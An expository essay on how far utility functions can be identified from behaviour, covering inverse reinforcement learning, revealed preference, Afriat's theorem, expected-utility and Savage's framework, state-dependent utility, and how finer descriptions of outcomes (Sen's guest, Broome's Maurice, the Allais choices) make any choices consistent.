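# Identifying utility functions from behaviour when states are described in rich detail

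## What does it mean to identify a utility function from behaviour?

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all try to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They usually represent the agent's aims as a utility function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen so that the agent chooses whatever has the highest number. Identifying a utility function from behaviour means recovering those numbers from the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two fields that attempt this. Economists infer preferences mainly to forecast what people would do under a different tax or price. Machine learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning and use it mainly to train machines from human demonstrations. The task is difficult in both fields because several utility functions usually fit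 the same behaviour equally well.

Suppose a woman leaves her house at eight every morning, walks to a café, drinks a coffee there and walks home. Her only alternative is to stay in, and she has no coffee at home. An observer might suppose that she wants coffee, and give 1 to any morning with coffee and 0 to any other. The observer might instead suppose that she wants the walk, and give 1 to any morning with a walk and 0 to any other. Or the observer might suppose that she wants to do exactly what she did, and give 1 to a morning on which she walks to that café at eight and drinks a coffee there, and 0 to everything else. Call these the coffee function, the walk function and the record function. All three assign a higher value to what she did than to staying in, so the observer can't distinguish between them by watching more mornings of the same kind.

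| Morning | Coffee function | Walk function | Record function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the café, drinks coffee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays in, no coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes coffee at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks round the park, no coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose the café closes and a friend gives her a coffee machine. An observer who chose the coffee function will expect her to stay in and use the machine, while one who chose the walk function will expect her to go to the park. The record function assigns 0 to everything she can still do, so it doesn't predict what she will do. It is a degenerate explanation because it fits the behaviour only by restating it.

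### Preferences, outcomes and expected utility

A menu is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion, and a choice is the option the agent takes from it. There is disagreement about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers understand it as a judgement that one option is more choice-worthy than another, and this judgement explains the choice. Many economists instead use "revealed preference", which defines a preference as just the choice or the disposition to choose. The difference matters to an observer because, if preferences are judgements, the woman might walk to the café out of habit and against her better judgement, and her walking would then be poor evidence of what she prefers.

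A utility function u represents an agent's preferences if u(A) is at least as high as u(B) exactly when the agent finds A at least as good as B. This extends to choices under uncertainty. An outcome is something that may happen and that the agent cares about. In decision theory, a state is a condition of the world that the agent does not control, and an act and a state together yield an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. Living on it has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of living on the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 =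 110, which is higher than 100, so she should go.

An observer on the quay sees only that she went to sea. With the same utilities, she would have gone if she believed the boat was seaworthy with any probability above about 0.44. She would also have gone at a probability of 0.3 if she valued life on a sound boat at 300. Different combinations of desires and beliefs can therefore explain the same choice. Researchers commonly remove this ambiguity by assuming that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

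Realists and constructivists disagree about what the recovered numbers stand for. As Thoma distinguishes them, realists take utility to be a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, while constructivists take it to be only a convenient summary of preferences. A constructivist needs only a function that fits the preferences, but a realist must also show that it matches the agent's actual desires. The mathematics can't show this, because an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility may also be representable in some other way.

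### Behaviour over time

What the woman does today can change what she is able to do next. The standard model of such sequences is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, and here the word means the situations in which the agent can find itself, not unknown facts about the world. It also has a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which is a utility paid step by step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so that the agent's total is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to a given moment. A policy is a full rule of behaviour: it gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value function V(s) is the highest expected total that the agent can obtain from state s onwards, and it satisfies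 the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum over all s′.

A policy is optimal if it always takes an action that attains this maximum.

Suppose the woman's world has two states, home and café, and she has two actions, stay and walk. She gets one coffee each time she arrives at the café, each coffee gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then V(home) = 1 + 0.9 × V(café) and V(café) = 0.9 × V(home), which gives about 5.26 and 4.74. Staying home for one turn before leaving would be worth only 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, so she walks to the café at once, then walks home so that she can come back for another coffee. If the reward is instead 1 for every walk in either direction and nothing for coffee, the value is 10 in both states and waiting a turn lowers it by 1, so the optimal policy is the same.

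Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation, inferring a reward from a policy and a known environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two answers are always available. One is a constant reward, which makes every action optimal, including the observed ones. The other rewards only the observed action in each state. If that reward is always 1, the observed policy collects 1 at every step, and no policy can collect more. In a model with few actions, this degenerate explanation can look like an ordinary motive. In the two-state model, for example, the observed action is always a walk, so the second answer is the same as the reward for walking.

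Randomness in the behaviour does not help. Suppose she goes out on nine mornings in ten, and the observer uses the common model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust note that the logarithm of the choice probabilities then always serves as a reward. Here the rewards are ln 0.9 = −0.105 for going out and ln 0.1 = −2.303 for staying in, and their exponentials are the original probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

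### Identification up to a class

No one can recover the exact numbers in a utility function from behaviour alone. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the first set shifted and rescaled. Researchers therefore speak of identification up to a class of equivalent functions. Evidence identifies a utility function up to a class if every function that fits the evidence belongs to the same class as the true one.

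How narrowly an observer must identify a reward function depends on what they want to use it for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general condition for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the evidence that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) be what the observer wants to compute from R, such as a policy. The evidence is sufficient if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

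The record function predicts behaviour on the next ordinary morning as well as the coffee function does, and the observer could make the same forecast without a utility function by copying the policy. Forecasting behaviour in new situations is harder. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour can mislead once a government alters the rules. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data alone could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish drivers' preferences and used them to compute how drivers would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue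 and cut emissions. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how well the estimated preferences hold outside the conditions in which people were observed.

Amin and Singh count two reward functions as equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every environment that could be built on the same states. They show that, when rewards are attached to states, equivalent functions differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a narrower class, in which scale matters too, because the agent's own reward is added to a known reward for the task. The known reward has fixed units, so doubling the agent's own utilities can change what it does. For example, someone who dislikes an errand by 1 unit will run it for a payment of 1.5, but someone who dislikes it by 2 units will refuse.

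Serving the agent's interests can require even more, as a pair of reward functions in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. Both reward only a single action in a single state. One gives 1 if the action leaves the agent where it is and 0.5 if it moves the agent to a second state; the other gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. In any environment, the action has a positive average reward under either function, so both functions rank policies identically, by how often and how soon the agent takes the action. But if a helper can choose between two environments, the difference matters. In one, the action keeps the agent in place. In the other, it moves the agent away, and the agent returns at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the function that favours staying gives totals of 10 and 2.63, and the function that favours moving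 gives 5 and 5.26. A helper with the wrong function would choose the worse environment, and could not have discovered the error by watching the agent act in either one.

### What the observer sees

The weakest evidence in common use is a single trajectory, the record of the states that the agent passed through and the actions it took there. An observer who watches the woman's mornings learns nothing about what she does when the café is shut if she has never found it shut. Cao and colleagues show that a long enough trajectory reveals the whole policy if every state keeps recurring, because the share of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action converges to the probability of that action in its policy. An agent that sometimes tries every action will usually keep returning to every state. An agent that always takes the best action may never enter some states, and Skalse and colleagues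 find that the reward in those states is then almost unconstrained. It only has to be low enough that avoiding them is still optimal.

An agent's policy is more informative than a record of its actions, because it includes what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Much of the theory assumes that the full policy is known, though Amin and Singh consider this assumption too strong for many applications. Even a complete policy describes behaviour in only one environment, and different utility functions can produce the same policy there. Amin and Singh give the example of a walker on a grid who takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever she starts. She may value only x, or she may also place a smaller value on another square, y, enough to make her pass through it when a shortest path allows. The policy is the same in both cases.

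The experimenter can move the walls. In one new layout, the walker's route shows that y does attract her. In another, she goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the experimenter some information about how much y is worth to her relative to x. Observing behaviour in several environments can therefore distinguish utility functions that no amount of observation in the original layout could. No such experiment can rule out a constant reward, because every policy is optimal under it. For this reason, Amin and Singh's definition of success requires the observer to recover any non-constant reward, up to scale and an added constant, but accepts any answer about an agent that is indifferent to everything.

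### Whether a function fits, and whether only one does

All of this assumes that some utility function fits, and concerns how many others do. Whether any fits is a separate question, but people often confuse the two, partly because the standard theorems cover both. The basic result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concerns a finite set of options. A utility function that represents the agent's preferences exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair of options and the comparisons are transitive, so that an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C. As for uniqueness, another function represents those preferences equally well if and only if it ranks the options in the same order.

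The answer to the existence question depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. Suppose the woman orders coffee when the café offers coffee and tea, and orders tea when it also offers hot chocolate. If the outcomes are the three drinks, her first order requires coffee to rank above tea and her second requires the reverse, so none of the six possible rankings without ties fits. Suppose the observer instead treats tea ordered when chocolate was on offer as a different outcome from tea ordered when it was not, and does the same for coffee. There are then five outcomes and 120 rankings. Her orders require only that coffee rank above tea on the short menu and that tea rank first on the long one, and 20 of the 120 rankings meet both conditions. Any other pair of orders from the same two menus would also have fitted exactly 20 rankings.

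This is a rich description because it distinguishes situations by the menu, the past or the action taken, so that utility may depend on them. There can be good reasons to use one. Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice under uncertainty is a standard reference, wanted an outcome to include everything that might happen to the person, and seeing hot chocolate on a menu might well change what it is like to drink tea. But as Thoma explains, if observers may divide outcomes as finely as they please, the conditions for a utility function no longer rule out much behaviour.

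Observing more choices can rule out functions that fit the earlier ones, perhaps all of them. Describing outcomes in finer detail lets more functions fit and makes it harder to rule them all out. The record function fits because the description treats the woman's actual morning as a separate outcome. If she one day walked past the open café without going in, the coffee function would be wrong, but the observer could rewrite the record function that evening to include the new morning.

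## How much do choices reveal when the options are described in a fixed way?

Suppose the observer must fix the list of options in advance. Tea then counts as the same option whatever else is on the menu. If the woman would choose hot chocolate over coffee, coffee over tea and hot chocolate over tea, the observer knows how she ranks the three drinks, but little more. Utilities of 0 for tea, 1 for coffee and 2 for hot chocolate fit the ranking, and so do 0, 99 and 100.

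A utility function fits a ranking of sure things if it puts them in the right order. So if one function u fits, the functions that fit are exactly those of the form f(u) with f strictly increasing. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. The gaps between its numbers carry no information, and neither do averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry compares a pair of options with utilities 2 and 4 to a pair with utilities 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, but raising the 5 to 10 gives the second pair the higher average without changing the ranking of the four options. An observer who knows only how the woman ranks the drinks therefore can't predict whether she would swap a coffee for a coin toss between tea and chocolate.

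### Purchases at known prices

An observer can infer more from purchases when prices are known, because prices show what else a shopper could have bought. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out which finite records of purchases a utility function can explain. *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) gives a new proof and an example with three purchases of two goods, which are called coffees and cakes here. The last three columns show what each week's basket would have cost at the prices in that row.

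| Week | Price of a coffee, a cake | Basket bought | Cost of week 1 basket | Cost of week 2 basket | Cost of week 3 basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 4 coffees, 1 cake | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2 coffees, 2 cakes | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2 coffees, 1 cake | 9 | 6 | 5 |

In week 1 the shopper spent 6 and could have bought either of the other baskets. The observer infers that four coffees and a cake are at least as good for her as two of each, which cost the same, and better than two coffees and a cake, which would have left her with 2 to spend. The second inference assumes that spare money is always of some use to her, because close to any basket there is another that she likes more. Without this assumption, a constant utility function would fit every record.

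The consistency condition, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is that these inferences never form a cycle, meaning a chain of baskets in which each is at least as good as the next and the last is better than the first. The record in the table meets this condition. It would have failed if a coffee had cost 1 and a cake 3 in week 2. In week 1, the shopper took four coffees and a cake when two of each also cost 6, which implies that the basket she took was at least as good. In week 2, she would have paid 8 for two of each when four coffees and a cake cost 7, which would imply that two of each was better.

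Afriat proved that some utility function fits any finite record that passes, and that the function can be continuous, increasing and concave. A function is concave if a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. The construction gives each week t a utility vₜ for the basket bought and a positive number λₜ for the value of an extra unit of money. For every pair of weeks s and t, these must satisfy

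vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t).

In the example, utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 for the three baskets work, with λ equal to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The right-hand side of the inequality, applied to a basket of a coffees and b cakes, gives one number for each week, and the basket's utility is the smallest of them:

u(a, b) = min { (a + 2b)/8, (a + b − 3)/2, a + b/2 − 5/2 }.

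In week 1 she could afford only baskets for which a + 2b was at most 6. For these, (a + 2b)/8 is at most 3/4, so none has a utility above 3/4, which is the utility of the basket she bought. The same argument applies to the other two weeks.

Many other functions fit this record too. One increasing transformation of u gives the three baskets utilities of 3, 1 and 0, but no concave function with these values can fit the record. In week 2 the shopper could have bought three coffees and a cake for 8, which is what she spent. She chose two of each instead, which has a utility of 1, so the utility of three coffees and a cake can be at most 1. But three coffees and a cake lie halfway between the baskets of weeks 1 and 3, so concavity would require a utility of at least 1.5. With the original values of 3/4, 1/2 and 0, concavity requires only 3/8, which is less than the 1/2 assigned to two of each.

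Polisson and Renou show that an observer can always avoid the conflict by choosing suitable utility numbers. Prices limit how large each step up the ranking can be relative to the steps below it. With finitely many purchases, the tightest limit is still above zero, so the observer can make each step small enough to satisfy all the limits. Assuming concavity therefore adds no prediction that the recorded purchases could contradict.

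This is true even if the shopper's actual preferences are not concave. Suppose she hates to mix beer and wine, and her utility from a beers and b wines is the larger of a and b. She spends all her money on the cheaper drink. So does someone whose utility is a + b, which is concave. If the prices are equal, a + b is the same however the money is divided, so that function still fits whatever the shopper buys. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1950 that the points at which preferences have the wrong curvature can't be observed in a competitive market.

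An observer who insists on concavity therefore fits the purchases equally well and rules out no shopper's behaviour, but discards the true function. The mistake matters when she isn't buying each drink at a fixed price. If a host offers her either five beers or a box of three beers and three wines, she will take the five beers, because 5 is more than 3. The observer, using a + b, will predict that she takes the box. A condition on utility functions can thus seem restrictive even though purchases at fixed prices provide no evidence for or against it. By contrast, some purchase records do conflict with the assumption that spare money is useful.

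### Lotteries

Choices among lotteries reveal the gaps between utilities. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theorem in 1944. Two of its four axioms, completeness and transitivity, carry over from the ranking of sure things: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. The other two are new:

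- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance p of A, with C otherwise.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. If u is one such function, the others are exactly the functions au + b with a positive, so the preferences determine everything about u except its scale and zero point.

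The encyclopedia's entry illustrates the method with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the observer assigns Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If the observer assigns them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's utility to Cardiff's.

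The same steps prove the theorem. By continuity, every outcome between the worst and the best is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and the observer takes the chance of the best outcome in that lottery as the outcome's utility. By independence, the observer can replace the outcome with this lottery wherever it appears as a prize. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, for example, becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery reduces to some chance of Cardiff, which equals its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance. She should therefore prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to the even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. An observer who had picked the ordinal utilities 0 for Amsterdam, 0.9 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff would have predicted the opposite, because the expected utilities would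 then be 0.40 for the Cardiff lottery and 0.45 for the Bangkok one.

In practice an observer sees only a few choices, not a complete ranking of lotteries. Suppose a traveller keeps Bangkok when the lottery gives her a 70% chance of Cardiff, but takes the lottery at 80%. On a scale where Cardiff is 1 and the lottery's other outcome is 0, her utility for Bangkok is between 0.7 and 0.8, and further offers can narrow the range. Even the exact number wouldn't show whether she feels more strongly than someone else. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 0.75, even though one longs for Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

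Polisson and Renou point out that concavity is now testable, because the observer can no longer freely change the spacing between utilities. Someone who prefers an even chance of £0 or £100 to a certain £50 gives £50 a utility below the average of the utilities of £0 and £100, which no concave function of money allows.

People also make choices that no utility function of money can fit. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, which uses lotteries with 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing otherwise. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second requires the reverse. The contradiction depends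 on counting every way of winning nothing as the same outcome. A person who would bitterly regret winning nothing after refusing a certain $2,400 might treat that as a different outcome from winning nothing in the second choice.

Critics also object to continuity, because many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. But the encyclopedia's entry points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

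### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

Most choices don't come with stated probabilities. Savage showed in 1954 how to infer beliefs and utilities together. In his framework the agent ranks acts, and every possible assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act. Suppose the observer offers the woman a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. If she bets on rain, she thinks rain is more likely than not. The observer can then put a number on her probability of rain by having her choose between bets on rain and bets on the results of repeated coin tosses. Savage proved that if her ranking satisfies his axioms, exactly one probability function and one utility function, up to scale and zero point, together explain it.

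The bet shows what she believes only if £10 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, notes that Savage requires that an outcome's desirability not depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose the observer drops this requirement. The table gives two explanations of how she values a bet that pays £a if it rains and £b if it stays dry.

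| Probability of rain | Utility of £a in the rain | Utility of £b in the dry | Expected utility of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | a | b | a/2 + b/2 |
| 1/4 | 2a | 2b/3 | a/2 + b/2 |

The expected utilities are equal for every a and b, so her choices among bets can't show whether she gives rain a probability of 1/2, or gives it a probability of 1/4 and values money three times as much when it rains. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) gives the general method. The observer chooses a positive number for each state, multiplies the state's probability by it, divides the utility in that state by it, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here the numbers are 1/2 for rain and 3/2 for dry weather. With other numbers, the observer could give rain any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

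Savage's axioms can't distinguish the two explanations, because they are conditions on the ranking of acts, which is the same under both. One of the axioms, state neutrality, requires only that she rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and she does, since she prefers more money to less in either weather. Savage's probability is unique because he considers only explanations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni calls this assumption a convention that choices cannot refute.

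Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, used two currencies to show that it may not even be clear which outcomes to treat as constant. Suppose a franc will be worth £0.50 if it rains and £1.50 if it stays dry, and the woman values every bet at the average of its two payoffs in pounds. Two observers can then apply Savage's theorem correctly and infer different probabilities of rain. An observer who takes the value of a pound as constant infers a probability of 1/2. Another observer offers her bets in francs and finds that she values a bet paying *a* francs if it rains and *b* francs if it stays dry at £(*a*/4 + 3*b*/4). If this observer takes the value of a franc as constant, the inferred probability is 1/4.

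Watching how she reacts to news doesn't help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. If her probability of rain started at 1/2, it rises to 3/4, and she values the bet at 3a/4 + b/4. If it started at 1/4, it rises to 1/2, and with her unequal utilities she values the bet at a + b/3. The second value is 4/3 times the first, so her choices are the same.

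If an observer already knows what an agent wants, the agent's behaviour can reveal what it believes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. The two treatments have equal expected utility at that point, so an experimenter who knows the utilities can use this equation to work out the agent's estimates of the treatments' effects.

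### Attempts to separate belief from utility

One remedy is to ask the woman what she would choose if the probabilities were given, for example if a fair coin decided whether it rained. Offered either £10 in the rain or £20 in the dry, she should take the £20 if money is worth the same to her in both, and the £10 if it is worth three times as much in the rain. Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) derives probabilities and state-dependent utilities together. A later generalisation, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), starts from two rankings, one of ordinary acts and one of lotteries that determine both the state and the prize, and requires the two rankings to agree within each state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove a similar theorem using imaginary acts in which a separate random experiment selects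 both the state and the prize.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares Karni and Schmeidler's system with one that they developed with Karl Vind, which relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability. Only the first system guarantees a unique answer. A more basic objection is that these methods involve choices nobody can actually offer, since a coin toss can't determine whether it rains. The observer has to rely on what the person says she would choose, and so gives up the aim of inferring everything from behaviour.

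The economist Jacques Drèze looked instead at agents who can influence the state, which is known as moral hazard. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a runner gets £100 for winning a race or £100 for losing it. She has no reason to care whether the toss comes before or after the race unless she can affect the result, in which case she wants it to come before so that she knows whether to try. Such influence can supply the missing comparison between states. As the payment for losing rises, she at some point switches from trying to win to trying to lose, and at that point both results are equally good for her.

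How much an observer can learn in this way depends on how much the agent can change the probabilities of the states. In *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini (2000) conclude that choices don't identify these probabilities when the agent has no influence over them. When she does, they find that identification is complete if the set of probabilities she can bring about is full-dimensional, meaning that the probabilities of different states aren't tied together except by having to add up to 1. Otherwise identification is partial, and the observer again needs hypothetical choices. The utilities are identified to the same extent as the probabilities.

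Karni's own theory also uses actions that affect what happens, and adds information that arrives before the agent acts. One of his examples is a patient who has a cholesterol test and then chooses a diet, an exercise regime and insurance. Suppose a policy paid so much after a heart attack that she would be equally well off with or without one. A bad test result would then give her no new reason to exercise. Karni defines such "constant utility bets" by patterns of this kind in the agent's choices, so the observer doesn't have to assume which payments are worth the same in every state. But he requires much richer data than a list of bets, because the agent must rank plans that specify an action and a bet for each possible test result.

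Another response is to keep Savage's theory and describe the outcomes more fully. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome should be described as "lemonade in hot weather". As the encyclopedia's entry explains, this makes it more plausible that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but it conflicts with Savage's requirement that the agent rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including the act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. No one could perform such an act, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about it.

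The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these impossible acts by letting agents rank only propositions that they consider possible. The drawback is a weaker uniqueness result, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

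## How does a finer description of outcomes make any set of choices consistent?

A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and her host eats the other. She takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she takes the small one, because leaving it for her host would be rude. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells this example from the economist Amartya Sen. If the outcomes are just the three fruits, no utility function fits her choices, because the large apple would need a higher utility than the orange, the orange a higher utility than the small apple, and the small apple a higher utility than the large one.

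The guest likes large apples but doesn't want to be rude, and taking the large apple is rude only when it leaves her host with the small one. An observer can therefore give 3 to a large apple that leaves the host an orange, 2 to the orange, 1 to the small apple and 0 to a large apple that leaves the host the small one. She then always chooses the option with the higher number. But an observer who knew nothing about manners would have no reason to distinguish the two outcomes in which she takes the large apple. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

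Philosophers use the term "individuation of outcomes" for deciding when two outcomes count as the same. Their standard example is Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out Maurice's reasons for his choices. He chooses home over Rome because cities bore him, and Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he chooses mountaineering over home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down a climb to stay at home. He sees turning it down for Rome as cultured rather than cowardly.

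| Menu | Maurice takes | Requirement if home is one outcome | Requirement if home is two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, Rome | Home | Home > Rome | Home when Rome was on offer > Rome |
| Rome, mountaineering | Rome | Rome > mountaineering | Rome > mountaineering |
| Mountaineering, home | Mountaineering | Mountaineering > home | Mountaineering > home when mountaineering was on offer |

If home is one outcome, the requirements form a loop, and the utility of home would have to be higher than itself. Splitting home into two outcomes turns the loop into a line that starts with one version of home and ends with the other, and assigning utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 along it satisfies all the requirements.

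The split would have worked whatever Maurice had chosen. There are eight ways to choose one option from each of the three menus. Leaving ties aside, a utility function on three outcomes can fit all of them except the two cycles, while one on the four outcomes can fit all eight. The menus pair one version of home with Rome, Rome with mountaineering, and mountaineering with the other version of home. No menu pairs the two versions of home, so the choices can't form a cycle.

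The observer could equally have split Rome into two outcomes. Mamou describes a woman called Mauricette who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome, so she prefers it to the mountains. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She ranks Rome first when the alternative was the mountains, then the mountains, then home, and last Rome when the alternative was home.

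The observer can't tell from those three choices which explanation is right, but might be able to tell from a choice among all three options. If Maurice still thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, he will go to Rome. Mauricette would be homesick in Rome, since she could have stayed at home, so she will go to the mountains. The observer can make these predictions because cowardice and homesickness are reasons that still apply when the set of options changes.

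### Every pattern of choice maximises some utility function

An observer who knows of no such reason can still rationalise any choices by making the whole menu part of the outcome. Let an outcome be a pair (x, A), which means taking option x from menu A, and suppose that the agent takes something from every menu. Define

u(x, A) = 1 if the agent takes x from A, and u(x, A) = 0 if not.

When the agent faces menu A, the only available outcomes are the pairs (x, A) for the options x on that menu. None of these pairs has a utility above 1, and at least one has a utility of 1 because the agent takes something. The options with the highest utility are therefore exactly the ones the agent takes. This is true of every menu, so the agent's choices maximise u.

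The proof also applies to someone who chooses at random. With four options there are 11 menus of two or more, and 20,736 ways to choose one option from each. Only 24 of these, one for each ranking of the options, maximise a utility function that depends only on the option chosen and has no ties, but all 20,736 maximise some utility function that may also depend on the menu. A similar construction covers behaviour over time if an outcome includes the whole history.

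This function is the record function applied to each menu separately. It can't predict what Maurice will do when all three options are available. Going to Rome when he could also have stayed home or gone mountaineering is a new outcome, and his earlier choices don't determine its utility.

### Disappointment and the Allais choices

Describing outcomes more finely can also make the Allais choices consistent with expected utility. The table shows the prizes for each ticket drawn in the version with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500.

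| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,500 | nothing | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | nothing |
| D | $2,500 | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom of his decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the principle says that if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them should depend only on what happens in that event. A and B pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first 34 tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

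But if winning nothing under B is a different outcome from winning nothing under D, because it comes with the disappointment of having given up a sure $2,400, then B and D no longer have the same consequences on ticket 34, and the principle doesn't apply.

To see how much disappointment this takes, suppose that each $100 has a utility of 1, and that winning nothing has a utility of 0 if no sure prize was on offer. D then has an expected utility of 0.33 × 25 = 8.25, and C has 0.34 × 24 = 8.16, so she prefers D. A has a utility of 24. If d is the utility of winning nothing after giving up a sure $2,400, B has an expected utility of

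0.33 × 25 + 0.66 × 24 + 0.01 × d = 24.09 + 0.01d.

She prefers A if d is below −9. If the same scale applies to losses, the disappointment must be worse for her than losing $900.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this account misdescribes some people who make such choices. Someone may care about how widely a lottery's prizes are spread, or how bad the worst one is. These are features of the whole lottery rather than of any one prize, so such a person needn't expect to feel differently about winning nothing in B and in D. In Buchak's theory, you calculate a lottery's value by starting with the utility of its worst prize. For each step up to a better prize, you add the gain in utility multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that better prize. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Lower weights make the agent more cautious.

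Suppose that each dollar is worth the same to her and that r(p) = p^1.3. She values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $41. She values A at $2,400 and B at about $2,393, and she values D at about $592 and C at about $590. She therefore makes the Allais choices even though she feels no disappointment.

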